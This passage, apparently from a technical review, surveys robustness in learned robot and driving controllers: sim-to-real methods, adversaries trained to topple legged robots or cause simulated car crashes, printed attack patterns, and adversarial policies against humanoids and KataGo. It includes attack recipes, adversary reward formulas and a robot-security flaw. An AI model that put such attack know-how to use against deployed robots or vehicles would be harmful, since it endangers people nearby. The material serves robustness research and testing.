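The left side describes the unmodified simulator and contains the joint accelerations $\ddot{q}$ multiplied by the robot's inertia $\bar{M}$, plus the effects of motion, gravity and contact with the ground. The right side contains the torque that the policy commands and the extra torque, which depends on the robot's state $s$. Domain randomization can produce only the patterns of extra torque that the simulator's formulas allow.

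To test this, the team added a spring to every joint of TOCABI, a simulated humanoid 180 centimetres tall. When a joint is 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from its starting angle, the spring pulls it back with a torque of 50 newton-metres. Varying the damping in training cannot prepare a policy for this, because damping acts only while a joint is moving.

The new method produces the extra torque with a small, untrained neural network with random weights. The weights stay fixed during each training episode and change for the next, so the policy has to cope with many different artificial errors, each consistent within its episode. The network can add up to 50 newton-metres at each joint. It acts on only half of the simulated robots because the policy would otherwise not learn a proper gait.

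Cha and colleagues compared this with ordinary domain randomization, which varied masses and friction by up to 40%, among other things, and with a method that applies random forces. The first three result columns show the robot's average speed in metres per second, against a target of 0.8. The last column shows how many of three trained policies fell within a minute when the robot had altered feet and walked on soft, rough ground.

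| Training method | Standard robot | Strong joint friction and damping | Springs in joints | Falls on soft, rough ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 3 of 3 |
| Random forces | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 2 of 3 |
| Torques from random networks | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0 of 3 |

All three policies trained with domain randomization fell within six seconds on the soft ground. The speed figures somewhat exaggerate domain randomization's weakness, since its policies were already slow on the standard robot. In another test with standard settings and the same target speed, their typical speed error was only 0.2 metres per second. The springs also cut the new method's speed by more than half.

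Changes that the simulator could represent did much less harm. Widening all the training ranges by 10% and varying the ground friction reduced success over 20 seconds from 94.1% to 89.5% with domain randomization and from 99.7% to 98.4% with the new method. Judged by this test alone, both methods would seem fairly robust.

Tests on the physical robot confirmed the difference. All three methods worked about equally well on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor. On a gym mat six centimetres thick, every policy trained with domain randomization fell, some of those trained with random forces fell or veered badly off course, and every policy trained with the new method got across. This is good evidence for one robot on one kind of soft ground, though few policies were tested.

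Engineers can also add the missing physics to the simulator. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, 2026) describes this approach for a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. Training varied the robot's foot friction, mass and balance and included random pushes, but moving the policy to the real robot remained difficult until the researchers added a learned model of its motors. They recorded joint movements on the robot and trained a network to predict the motors' torque. The final policy walked on gravel and sand and recovered from three increasingly hard kicks. The paper doesn't report failure rates with and without the motor model, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

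### When realism gets in the way of learning

An accurate simulator can also make a task harder to learn. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that this is a particular problem for large humanoids. The policies controlling these robots choose target joint angles, and a simple controller applies a torque equal to a stiffness $K_p$ times the joint's distance from its target. The stiffness has to grow with the robot's mass times its height, or the joints will sag under the robot's weight.

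A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much, so it needs 16 times the stiffness. Motors scaled up in the same way deliver only eight times the torque. The larger robot's motors therefore reach their torque limit when a joint is half as far from its target as in the smaller robot.

A policy begins learning by trying random targets. On a light robot, the resulting stutter soon turns into quick steps, from which the policy learns to stand and walk. On a heavy robot, the same targets keep driving the motors to their limits, which slows learning. Engineers can lower the stiffness to make learning easier, but the policy then transfers badly to the real robot.

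Morgenstein and colleagues also see a drawback in how companies have responded to overcautious policies. Many now randomize less and focus on matching one simulator closely to the robot. After months of such work, switching to another simulator is difficult, even if the new one is better for learning.

One solution is to train two policies in sequence. The first learns in a simplified simulator with low stiffness and no joint friction, delay or torque limits, while a separate network learns to predict the robot's next posture and foot contacts. The second policy then trains in the accurate simulator, with a reward for following the predicted postures, so it learns to produce the same movement with realistic motors.

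The team used this method to get Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo, to walk without any further training on the robot itself. The paper makes a good case that an accurate simulator can slow learning for heavy robots. But it reports no success rates and no comparison with a policy trained only in the accurate simulator, so it doesn't show how much the second round of training helps.

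## Small perturbations chosen to make a controller fail

A controller that copes with a wide range of random disturbances can still fail when someone chooses the disturbance. In an early demonstration, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, 2017) trained policies to play four Atari games, froze them, and altered the images they received. Each input was four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.001, far too little for a person to see, often cut the score by half or more.

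Such faint noise does harm because the attacker picks the direction in which each pixel changes. Huang's team used a standard technique, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\eta$ is the perturbation, and $J$ grows as the policy's preference for its original action weakens. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows whether brightening or darkening a given pixel increases $J$. The attack shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases $J$.

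Suppose a controller's score for moving the paddle up is a weighted sum of 28,224 pixel values, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel shifts by 0.001 in the direction that lowers the sum, the sum falls by 28,224 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.28. If each pixel shifts in a random direction instead, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically changes by about 0.0017, which is 168 times less. Real networks are more complicated, but they respond to such small changes enough like a weighted sum for the method to work.

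Another version of the attack changed a few pixels by a large amount. In Pong, it drew a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the shot. Huang and colleagues also tried black-box attacks, in which the attacker trains a separate policy for the same game, calculates perturbations for that policy, and uses them on the victim. These attacks were weaker, but in most games they still lowered the score considerably, even when the two policies were trained with different algorithms.

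The faintest of these attacks would be hard to use in practice. Ordinary digital images store brightness in 256 levels, and rounding to the nearest level removes a change of 0.001, so an attacker would have to write directly to the network's input.

### Why a sequence can do more than a single change

Huang's method treats each image separately and looks for the change that most damages the next action. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this focus on immediate damage as typical of the earliest attacks. One wrong action can lose a point in Pong, but a walking robot's policy may choose a new action 50 times a second, so it can usually correct a bad one before the robot falls.

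To see how small errors can add up, consider a robot that rocks from side to side as it walks. Let $a_t$ be its tilt in degrees at step $t$, and $u_t$ the tilt that a push adds, at most one degree either way:

$$a_{t+1} = -0.9\,a_t + u_t$$

The minus sign means the robot leans left and right in turn, and the 0.9 means each swing is 10% smaller than the last. The robot falls if it tilts by more than 8 degrees. A single push tilts it by one degree, and the effect dies out. The effect of repeated pushes, none stronger than that one, depends on their directions. Constant pushing to one side makes the robot sway towards a steady tilt of about half a degree, because each push partly cancels the previous swing. Pushes in random directions typically produce a tilt of 2.3 degrees. But if the pushes alternate in time with the rocking, the tilt grows towards 10 degrees, and the robot falls at the sixteenth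 push.

The attacker has to learn when to apply a perturbation, and can do so with reinforcement learning. Because the victim's weights are frozen, the attacker can treat the robot and its policy as one environment and train a second policy, the adversary, in it. The adversary observes the robot, chooses a perturbation at each step, and earns reward when the robot performs badly. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), an earlier attack made a simulated agent stop moving, while an adversary trained this way made it move away from its goal.

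### Training an adversary to topple a robot

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained adversaries against two walking policies for the four-legged robot ANYmal. One was a simple policy that walks without seeing the ground. The other, which is much more capable, has memory and receives 208 measurements of the ground's height. It helped a team win the Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

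Each adversary was a small neural network trained with PPO. It received the same observations as its victim, including the positions and speeds of the joints, and chose a new perturbation each time the victim chose an action. Against the simple policy, it could push the robot's body horizontally with up to 100 newtons along each axis, about a fifth of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot. Against the contest policy, it could change three kinds of input:

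| What the adversary controls | Range |
|---|---|
| Speed command, forwards and sideways | −0.5 to 0.5 metres per second |
| Turning command | −0.5 to 0.5 radians per second |
| Error in the robot's estimate of its orientation | −3 to 3 degrees on each axis |
| Force on the feet | −15 to 15 newtons |

These values could change by at most a tenth of their maximum every 0.02 seconds, so an orientation error took at least 0.4 seconds to go from 3 degrees in one direction to 3 degrees in the other.

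For making the robot fall over, the adversary's reward at each step was

$$r_t = -1 + 0.1\,g_z + 0.05\,(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + 5\sum_j \max\left(0,\ \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\lim,j}} - 1\right)$$

The −1 applies until the robot fails, so the adversary does better the sooner the run ends. The other terms are reward shaping, without which the adversary would get no sign of progress until it caused a failure. The value of $g_z$ rises from −1 when the robot is upright to 1 when it has overturned, and $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ measure how fast the body rolls and pitches. The last term grows when the torque $\tau_j$ at a joint exceeds its limit.

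Shi's team also tried a simpler and more common reward for the adversary, the negative of the robot's own reward, but it failed to make the robot fall. Most of a walking reward measures performance, such as following the commanded speed with little torque. Suppose a robot that walks badly loses half a point per step. The adversary then gains 250 points by keeping it stumbling for 500 steps, but gains nothing more once it falls. The adversary therefore learned to make the robot walk badly, which is reward hacking because the attack was meant to make it fall.

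| Adversary's reward | Training iterations | Robot falls |
|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 240 | Yes |
| Without the tilt and shaking terms | 650 | Yes |
| Without the torque term | 720 | Yes |
| Without the −1 per step | 280 | No |
| Negative of the robot's own reward | 320 | No |

The fourth row probably failed for a similar reason to the fifth. Without the −1, the adversary earns points for shaking the robot only while the robot stays up.

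The team also had to keep the attacks smooth. Without this constraint, training produced an adversary whose output jumped back and forth between the largest allowed values, which real sensor errors rarely do. Shi and colleagues therefore penalised the adversary network's *Lipschitz constant*, the most that its output can change for a given change in its input. This constant is difficult to calculate exactly, so they penalised an upper limit on it, found by multiplying together a measure of the size of each layer's weights. The resulting attacks rose and fell gradually and still worked.

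### What push tests and people missed

For comparison, Shi's team ran four standard push tests on the simple policy in simulation, with the robot walking on flat ground. They applied a constant push in a random direction, random pushes that changed every two seconds, maximum-strength pushes in random directions that also changed every two seconds, and a single random impact lasting 0.2 seconds. None of these made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, whereas the learned adversary made it fall every time.

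A thousand trials without a fall suggest that such random pushes topple the robot less than 0.3% of the time, but this estimate does not apply to pushes that respond to the robot's movements. The comparison somewhat favours the adversary, because it could change its force far more often than the standard tests did.

A contest with human attackers removed most of that advantage. The team invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simulated robot with joysticks. They could push its body with up to 100 newtons along each axis and change its sideways and turning commands. After learning the controls, each had five minutes, and only three made the robot fall. Their successful attacks took an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. An adversary limited to five changes per second, without information about the joints, needed 1.38 seconds, or about seven changes. It also made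 the robot roll over much faster.

Five minutes is little time compared with an adversary's training, so the contest doesn't show how well a patient human attacker could do. But engineers often look for weaknesses by pushing a robot and watching how it reacts. The 97 people with relevant experience found nothing, even though the simple policy had not trained with random pushes, which suggests that such informal checks can miss serious weaknesses.

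Shi and colleagues trained a similar policy while applying random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. This policy withstood stronger attacks than one trained without the random forces, but a new adversary limited to 100 newtons still made it fall.

### Three degrees of error

The contest policy was harder to defeat. Within the ranges in the table above, an adversary did not make the robot fall by changing only the commands, only the orientation estimate or only the forces on the feet, but it did by changing any two of them together. One reason may be that a command can bring the robot into a position where a small misjudgement of its tilt matters. In simulation, one adversary turned the robot towards the edge of a flight of stairs before making it fall there. On flat ground, it attacked without turning the robot first.

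Shi's team then tried the attack on a physical ANYmal on flat ground, using commands and orientation errors. They left out forces because they could not reproduce them accurately. As the simulator had predicted, the robot lost its balance with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees but kept walking when the errors were scaled down to 2 degrees. In the 3-degree run, the team stopped the test just before the robot hit the ground.

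These bounds are realistic. When the team compared ANYmal's estimate of its orientation with measurements from external cameras, the error reached almost 3 degrees as the robot walked on a flat indoor floor. Errors tend to be larger on uneven or slippery ground. The team left out errors in the joint sensors because modern sensors measure joint angles almost perfectly. Half a metre per second is also an ordinary walking command.

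Unlike natural errors, those in the attack follow the robot's movements and grow at the worst moment, just as the robot receives the worst possible commands. Shi and colleagues call the risk of such failures in operation non-negligible, but their tests cannot measure it. They also note that this policy has rarely failed in the real world. However, they did not attack the 208 height measurements, where there may be further weaknesses.

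Controllers that are not learned can have such weaknesses too. In simulation, the team used the same method and ranges to topple another four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. Instead of a neural network, it used a *model predictive controller*, which repeatedly calculates the best next movements from a physical model of the robot.

### Retraining and attacking again

Attacks also provide training data. Shi's team trained the contest policy further in simulation, replacing the usual random disturbances with the learned adversary 5% of the time. They kept this share small because a robot that keeps falling tends to learn overly cautious behaviour. The training made the robot more robust and changed its error in following speed commands by less than 0.01 metres per second on all four kinds of terrain tested.

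The team then trained new adversaries against the retrained policy. All of them failed, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. This held in simulation and on the physical robot, which an operator also pushed during the tests. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the original policy quickly lost its balance when disturbed, while the retrained one recovered.

A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the method cannot guarantee that it has found every weakness. Each training run usually settles on a single strategy, so another run might find a weakness that the first missed. In one experiment, the team trained the simple policy with random pushes from the front and back but none from the side. A first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. Retraining fixed this, and anyone who then tested only pushes to the left would have concluded that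 the robot was safe. But a second adversary toppled it by pushing to the right, and the robot resisted pushes to both sides only after another round of retraining.

### A few strikes per drive

An attacker does not need to interfere for the whole drive, because a car turning left across traffic, for example, is in danger for only a few seconds. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) introduced attacks limited to a few time steps. According to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), early methods chose those steps by simple rules, such as attacking when the policy strongly favored one action or when the expected reward was high.

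In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) trained an adversary to attack driving policies in SUMO, a traffic simulator. The policies controlled only the car's acceleration. They observed the car's speed and direction, and the distance, angle, speed and direction of the six nearest vehicles. At each step, the adversary decided whether to attack and which acceleration to induce. A separate calculation then looked for a small change to the observations that would make the policy choose that acceleration.

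Fan and colleagues gave their adversary one point for a collision and nothing else. As with the walking robot, negating the driver's reward would have been a mistake. That reward was the car's speed as a share of the maximum, minus one point for a collision, and an undisturbed drive earned about 26 points. An adversary with the negated reward would gain only one point more by crashing the car than by stopping it at the same moment.

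When turning left at a junction without traffic lights, the four victims crashed in 88% to 98% of attacked drives, after an average of 2 to 3.5 attacks per drive. Without an attack, they crashed in 0% to 20% of drives. Random attacks at 22 to 26 of the 30 possible steps caused crashes in only 38% to 76% of drives. An adversary that could set the car's acceleration directly did only slightly better than the disguised attack, causing crashes in 94% to 100% of drives.

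Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) tested a stricter version of the attack in *Sharpening the Spear*, letting the adversary attack at most four times per drive. With so few attempts, an adversary rarely causes a collision early in training and has little to learn from. They therefore trained a network to imitate earlier successful attacks and rewarded the new adversary for acting like that network. They reduced this guidance as the adversary improved. The tests, also in SUMO, covered a left turn and a merge from an on-ramp, with victims trained by PPO, SAC and TD3. The table gives the percentage of drives that ended in a collision.

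| Victim and task | No attack | Attack without guidance | Attack with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, left turn | 2 | 54.7 | 63.7 |
| PPO, merge | 0 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| SAC, left turn | 1 | 72.3 | 81.2 |
| SAC, merge | 1 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| TD3, left turn | 1 | 39.2 | 80.5 |
| TD3, merge | 0 | 65.5 | 56.0 |

The guided attack averaged about three strikes per drive. Guidance helped the attack most in the left turn but made it less effective in one of the merges.

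These victims were much weaker than the driving policies described earlier. Each had trained for 14,000 time steps, fewer than 500 full-length drives, whereas the CARLA policy of Jaeger and colleagues trained for 300 million. The adversaries trained for 512,000 steps. The results show that a few well-timed errors can cause a crash, but the collision rates are weak evidence of how often better-trained policies would crash under such attacks.

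In practice, an attacker would also need the car's weights or a good substitute for them, because the methods that calculate the changes to the observations need the gradients of a policy network. Fan and colleagues still describe the 2024 version as black-box because the adversary receives only the car's observations and actions.

### A printed pattern and a small robot

The attacks on ANYmal and on the simulated cars put false values directly into the controller. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) tested an attack that needs only a pattern printed on a sheet of paper. (This is not the Pan of the highway-ramp experiment.) The target was an Anki Vector, a small robot that had learned to use its camera to drive around an enclosure without hitting anything. The pattern was meant to make the robot choose a bad action, such as driving into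 the wall.

Printers shift colours, cameras add noise, and a printed sheet can't be placed exactly, so the team designed the pattern to work across random changes of position, brightness, contrast and rotation. In the black-box version, they changed pixels slightly and observed how the policy's output changed. Doing this for every pixel takes 14,112 queries per image. They cut this to about 6,000 by concentrating on regions where the first samples had a large effect. They also used one pattern for many images.

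The robot faced the pattern from 50 angles. With the sheet directly in front, it chose the bad action the attacker intended in 50% of the views when the attacker could only query the policy, and in 55% when the attacker knew the weights. With the sheet to the side, above or below, the rates were 29% to 48%. These rates measure wrong actions rather than collisions, and a robot that chooses again at the next moment might recover. The test shows that a printed attack can work despite real-world imperfections, but a toy in a small enclosure is much easier to fool than a car with several cameras and a separate safety check.

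### Who could do this outside a laboratory

The attack on the physical ANYmal requires reading the robot's sensors in real time and changing both its commands and its estimate of its own orientation. Someone who has broken into the robot's software might be able to do this, but a bystander could not. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) describes flaws that could give outsiders such access. Robots made by the Chinese company Unitree had a Bluetooth vulnerability that could let an attack spread from one robot to the next. They also kept a permanent connection to the manufacturer's servers, through which someone could reach a robot without its operator knowing.

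An intruder with that much control could order the robot to walk off a ledge, so he would hardly need a carefully timed error of 3 degrees. A subtle attack would make sense mainly if other software blocked dangerous commands or the intruder wanted the fall to look like an accident. For most robots, preventing break-ins is therefore more urgent than defending the walking policy against small false inputs.

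An attacker can push the robot without breaking into its systems, but the contest showed that a person would struggle to deliver the right sequence of pushes, and a hard kick would be easier. Changing what the robot sees is more practical because the attacker can work out a pattern on their own copy of the robot.

Pan's team considers changes to the physical environment, such as road conditions, a more realistic threat than false observations. In a racing simulator, the team trained an adversary to vary the road's grip and bumps by up to 10% to make the car end up in a chosen bad position. The attack was fairly weak, getting the car only about 9% closer to that position than random changes did.

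### What the results mean without an attacker

Even if nobody can carry out these attacks, they show how a controller handles measurement noise. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) points out that an adversary can represent the worst possible noise. The designers of a policy that could withstand every error of up to 3 degrees would not need to know which of those errors are likely. If a policy fails under one particular sequence of errors, the danger depends on how often similar errors occur by chance.

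At two steps per second, pushes in random directions would make the rocking robot from the earlier example fall about once every few hours. A short test would probably miss this, but a company with a thousand such robots would see falls every hour. Real disturbances are not independent from one step to the next, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

Some harmful perturbations do not depend on timing. In *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) searched for harmful constant errors in each motor's strength, which wear or a poor motor model could cause. In the worst combination, errors of 30% or more greatly reduced the reward of a simulated four-legged walker. Even errors of 50% hardly affected a simulated humanoid, perhaps because it had fallen often during training and learned to avoid falling. Because wear persists, such a fault is more likely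 than a precisely timed sequence to occur without an attacker.

The best evidence that these weaknesses matter in ordinary use comes from a physical humanoid, the Unitree G1. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained an adversary that could disturb the robot's sensing and motors but was penalized for each attack. It did not disturb the robot on flat ground, but attacked as the robot began to climb stairs. In simulation, a policy trained with domain randomization succeeded in 94.4% of runs under random disturbances and in none under the adversary's attacks, which had the same limits. A policy trained against the adversary succeeded in 97.4% of runs under random disturbances and 95.7% under attack.

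The team then tested both policies on the real robot, with no attacker present. Each policy made 20 attempts on each of five kinds of terrain.

| Terrain | Domain randomization | Trained against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Overall, successful attempts rose from 64 to 90 out of 100. The robot's laser-based height map often missed thin ridges where two surfaces met, and these ridges frequently tripped the first policy but not the second. Some of the improvement may come from extra training, since the second policy started from a policy that could already walk.

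## Opponents that defeat a fixed policy

An attacker who cannot tamper with a robot's sensors, commands or software may still be able to share a space with it. Another car on the road, or another robot in a contest, changes what the victim senses just by moving. An adversarial policy influences the victim only in this way.

### Why a frozen victim is easier to beat

When two policies learn at the same time, what each learns about the other is soon out of date. Suppose one player in rock-paper-scissors favours rock. The second learns to play paper, the first switches to scissors, the second switches to rock, and training can keep cycling this way.

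If the first player is now fixed at 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, the second player only has to try each move for a while and keep the best. Paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, so if a win counts 1 and a loss −1, it gains an average of 0.1 points per round. Rock breaks even, and scissors loses 0.1.

Gleave and colleagues apply the same idea to robots. In a two-player game, the next state $s'$ depends on the current state $s$, the adversary's action $a_\alpha$ and the victim's action $a_\nu$. If the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ never changes, the attacker can average over the victim's actions:

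$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\,T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)\,\right]$$

$T$ gives the probability of each next state in the original game, and $T_\alpha$ gives it in the game the attacker faces. The victim's action no longer appears on the left side of the equation because, as in the attacks on walking robots, the victim is now part of the environment. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO can therefore train the attacker. If the victim has memory, its contents count as part of the state. The attacker doesn't need to know $T$, because it can learn by trial and error, playing against the victim many times.

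In the rock-paper-scissors example, a player who chooses each move a third of the time breaks even against everyone, while the frozen player loses 0.1 points per round to the best possible opponent. This loss measures the frozen player's weakness and is called its *exploitability*. More generally, a policy's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent gains against it than it would if both sides played a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

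Nobody can calculate the best possible opponent against a simulated humanoid's policy, but a trained adversary's results give a lower bound on how exploitable that policy is.

### A blocker that never stands up

Gleave's team attacked humanoid policies that other researchers had trained and published. In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a runner has to cross a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. The other games are a penalty shootout and sumo, in which a robot wins by staying up after its opponent has fallen. Each robot senses the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's.

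The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victims' training. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw, so the reward did not favor any particular way of winning.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary played the blocker. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, but the runner usually fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games, while a blocker trained through self-play won 47%.

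To find out why, Gleave and colleagues prevented the runner from observing the blocker. They replaced the blocker's joint positions in the runner's input with fixed values from a typical starting pose and changed nothing else.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

A runner that cannot see its opponent does worse against a normal blocker but wins 99% of games against the adversary, which lies on the floor. Lying there therefore does little to block the runner physically, and the adversary wins only because of how the runner's network responds to seeing its pose.

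An ideal decision-maker never does worse with more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. But the runner had not learned to ignore a strange body on the floor. Sensing more about other agents can improve a robot's ordinary performance, but it can also give those agents another way to influence the robot.

### Why strangeness alone does not explain the wins

The runner had presumably never met an opponent that lay on the floor, but victims in You Shall Not Pass and sumo coped with unfamiliar behaviour unless training had selected that behaviour to defeat them. Gleave and colleagues tested this with two simple opponents, one that moved its joints at random and one that did not move them. Each won less than 1% of its matches in both games.

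The evidence from the penalty shootout is less clear because the random and motionless goalkeepers won up to 30% to 50% of games, so the kickers often failed without skilled opposition. The trained adversaries still did better than the normal goalkeepers against most kickers, again without standing up.

Sumo was harder for the attacker because a robot that falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of its games while trying to tackle the adversary. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents did.

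The attack worked much less well in a version of sumo with four-legged robots. Gleave's team suspected that the attack works better when the adversary controls more of the values in the victim's input. A humanoid opponent contributes 24 joint-position values, and a four-legged one contributes 15. More values allow more combinations that training never covered. The result is only weak evidence for this explanation, because a four-legged robot is also harder to tip over.

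The team also recorded 128 values inside the victims' networks as they played different opponents. They fitted a statistical model to the values from matches against a normal opponent, then used it to measure how likely the values from other matches were. Matches against the adversary produced the least likely values, which also varied more than usual from step to step. But matches against the random opponent produced values almost as unlikely, even though that opponent hardly ever won in two of the games. Unusual network activity therefore accompanies the attack but is not enough to cause a defeat. An alarm based on this activity could also go off when the robot meets someone harmless. In humanoid sumo, even normal opponents that the model had not been fitted to produced values as unlikely as those from the random opponent.

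### Retraining the runner

Gleave and colleagues tried two ways of retraining the runner against the adversary that beat it. A runner retrained only against the adversary learned to beat it but lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Another runner, which faced either the adversary or a normal blocker, chosen at random before each game, kept most of its skill, although the normal blocker's share of wins rose from 48% to 57%. The original adversary won only about 10% of games against either retrained runner.

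The team then froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original adversary had before the retraining. They also lay on the ground, but in the runner's way, and tripped it. They beat the original runner too.

After one round of retraining, the runner was just as easy to beat as before, but new adversaries had to get in its way, whereas the first could win without contact. A robot on the floor is a real obstacle that a good runner would have to step over. Gleave's team took the change as a sign that more rounds of retraining, with a larger and more varied set of opponents, might work.

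### What self-play leaves untested

Self-play did not protect the victims from this kind of attack, even though they had trained against opponents that were learning to beat them. Some idealised forms of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium, but the adversary's 86% win rate shows that the runner and its training partner had not reached one.

They had probably settled into a local equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing its behaviour slightly. A blocker that stands and pushes well does worse if it starts to wobble, so self-play is unlikely to produce one that lies down. Gleave's adversary began with random weights, far from anything its victim had met in training, and did not yet play well enough for falling over to make its results worse.

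Self-play also works best when policies can be ranked by strength, so that a policy that beats a strong opponent also beats weaker ones. Professionals reliably beat amateurs at football and sumo, which suggests that these games allow such a ranking. But the blinded runner doesn't fit one. It beats the adversary, the adversary beats the normal runner, and the normal runner does better than the blinded one against ordinary blockers. Testing a policy only against strong opponents can therefore miss an opponent that beats it but is weak against everyone else.

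### Later attacks and attacks on unseen victims

PPO rewards the adversary for winning but gives it no direct information about how its behaviour affects the victim. In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Guo and colleagues supplied that information. Their attacker trains a network to imitate the victim, then uses it to estimate when the victim's decisions depend most on what the adversary does. At those moments, the adversary earns extra reward for changing the victim's action. It won an average of 60% of simulated robot contests, compared with 50% for Gleave's method, and reached a 50% win rate in 11 million training iterations instead of 20 million. The attacker has to know what the victim observes and does, but not its weights. Wu's team also retrained its victims. They learned to beat the adversary but then lost to ordinary opponents, as did the runner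 that Gleave's team retrained against the adversary alone.

*Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) also builds an imitation of the victim into the attack and reports higher rates of wins and draws than earlier methods. Victims retrained against its adversaries also became substantially more resistant to adversaries from other algorithms.

All these attackers could practise on the victim itself. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) tested whether an attacker needs this practice. In the simulation, a robot carries two boxes to a cart while a simulated person walks about on the other side of a road that neither can cross. The person can't touch the robot, the boxes or the cart, so the robot could ignore the person. The robot earns up to 6 points for the boxes and loses 0.005 points per time step, for at most 500 steps.

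In one study, researchers trained five robots alongside a person who moved at random, and all five scored close to the maximum. They then trained three adversarial versions of the person against each robot. Some of these learned to loiter near the edge of the map, and the robot would stop on its way to a box and stay still until time ran out. Average scores fell by as much as 126%, to below zero.

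Some adversaries also worked against robots they had not been trained on. One reduced such a robot's average score by 6.05 points, and an adversary trained on a different robot sometimes did more damage than those trained on the target itself. An attacker might therefore succeed by training an adversary on a similar robot, but the effect varied too much between robots to be reliable.

This robot received only a few exact positions, so neither poor vision nor a large number of inputs can explain the failure. The failure more likely came from how the person moved during training. Someone who picks each action at random keeps doubling back and is typically only about 18 steps from where they began after 500 steps, so the robots rarely encountered a person at the edge of the map.

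Lim and Soh trained new robots with a person who kept walking in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before choosing another. Without obstacles, such a person would typically end up about 74 steps from the starting point. The adversaries no longer had a visible effect on these robots, and every average score was between 5.27 and 5.60. Broader training was enough in this small world, but Lim and Soh doubt that anyone could cover all the relevant situations so thoroughly in a more complex one.

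The humanoids and the box-carrying robot were not very capable, so greater skill might have protected them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go by self-play and plays far better than any human. They trained an adversary with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97% of games against superhuman versions of KataGo, though it loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the adversary's games and, without computer assistance, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. KataGo's developer then added such positions to its training. This stopped the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 47% of games against the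 updated program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and new adversaries beat them all. They won 91% of games against a KataGo version with much more of the same training, 81% against one hardened through nine rounds of attack and retraining, and 78% against a program with a different type of network. Examining more positions per move helped in some cases. When the hardened program examined eight times as many, the adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4%, but another adversary still won 42% of games against the same program when it examined many more.

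### Hostile traffic

Sumo and Go are *zero-sum* games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If a policy loses badly to a weak player, it has made mistakes. In driving, road users depend on each other's cooperation, and even a perfect driver can't stop someone from ramming the car. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games partly for this reason. A crash caused by an adversary is weak evidence of a flaw in a driving policy until someone shows that the policy could have avoided it.

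Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a car to cause collisions and proposed using that car's training and test results to compare how reliable different driving systems are. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, object that in the 2018 paper's examples the hostile car came from behind at high speed, so the other car could hardly have escaped and the hostile driver would have been to blame. They make a similar objection to a method that controlled simulated pedestrians, who were at fault in most of the collisions it found.

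Kuutti's team therefore put the adversary in front. The other car has to stay two seconds behind it on a straight highway. The adversary can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared and accelerate at up to 2, within a fixed range of speeds. Its reward increases as the gap in seconds shrinks. It does not interfere with the other car's sensors.

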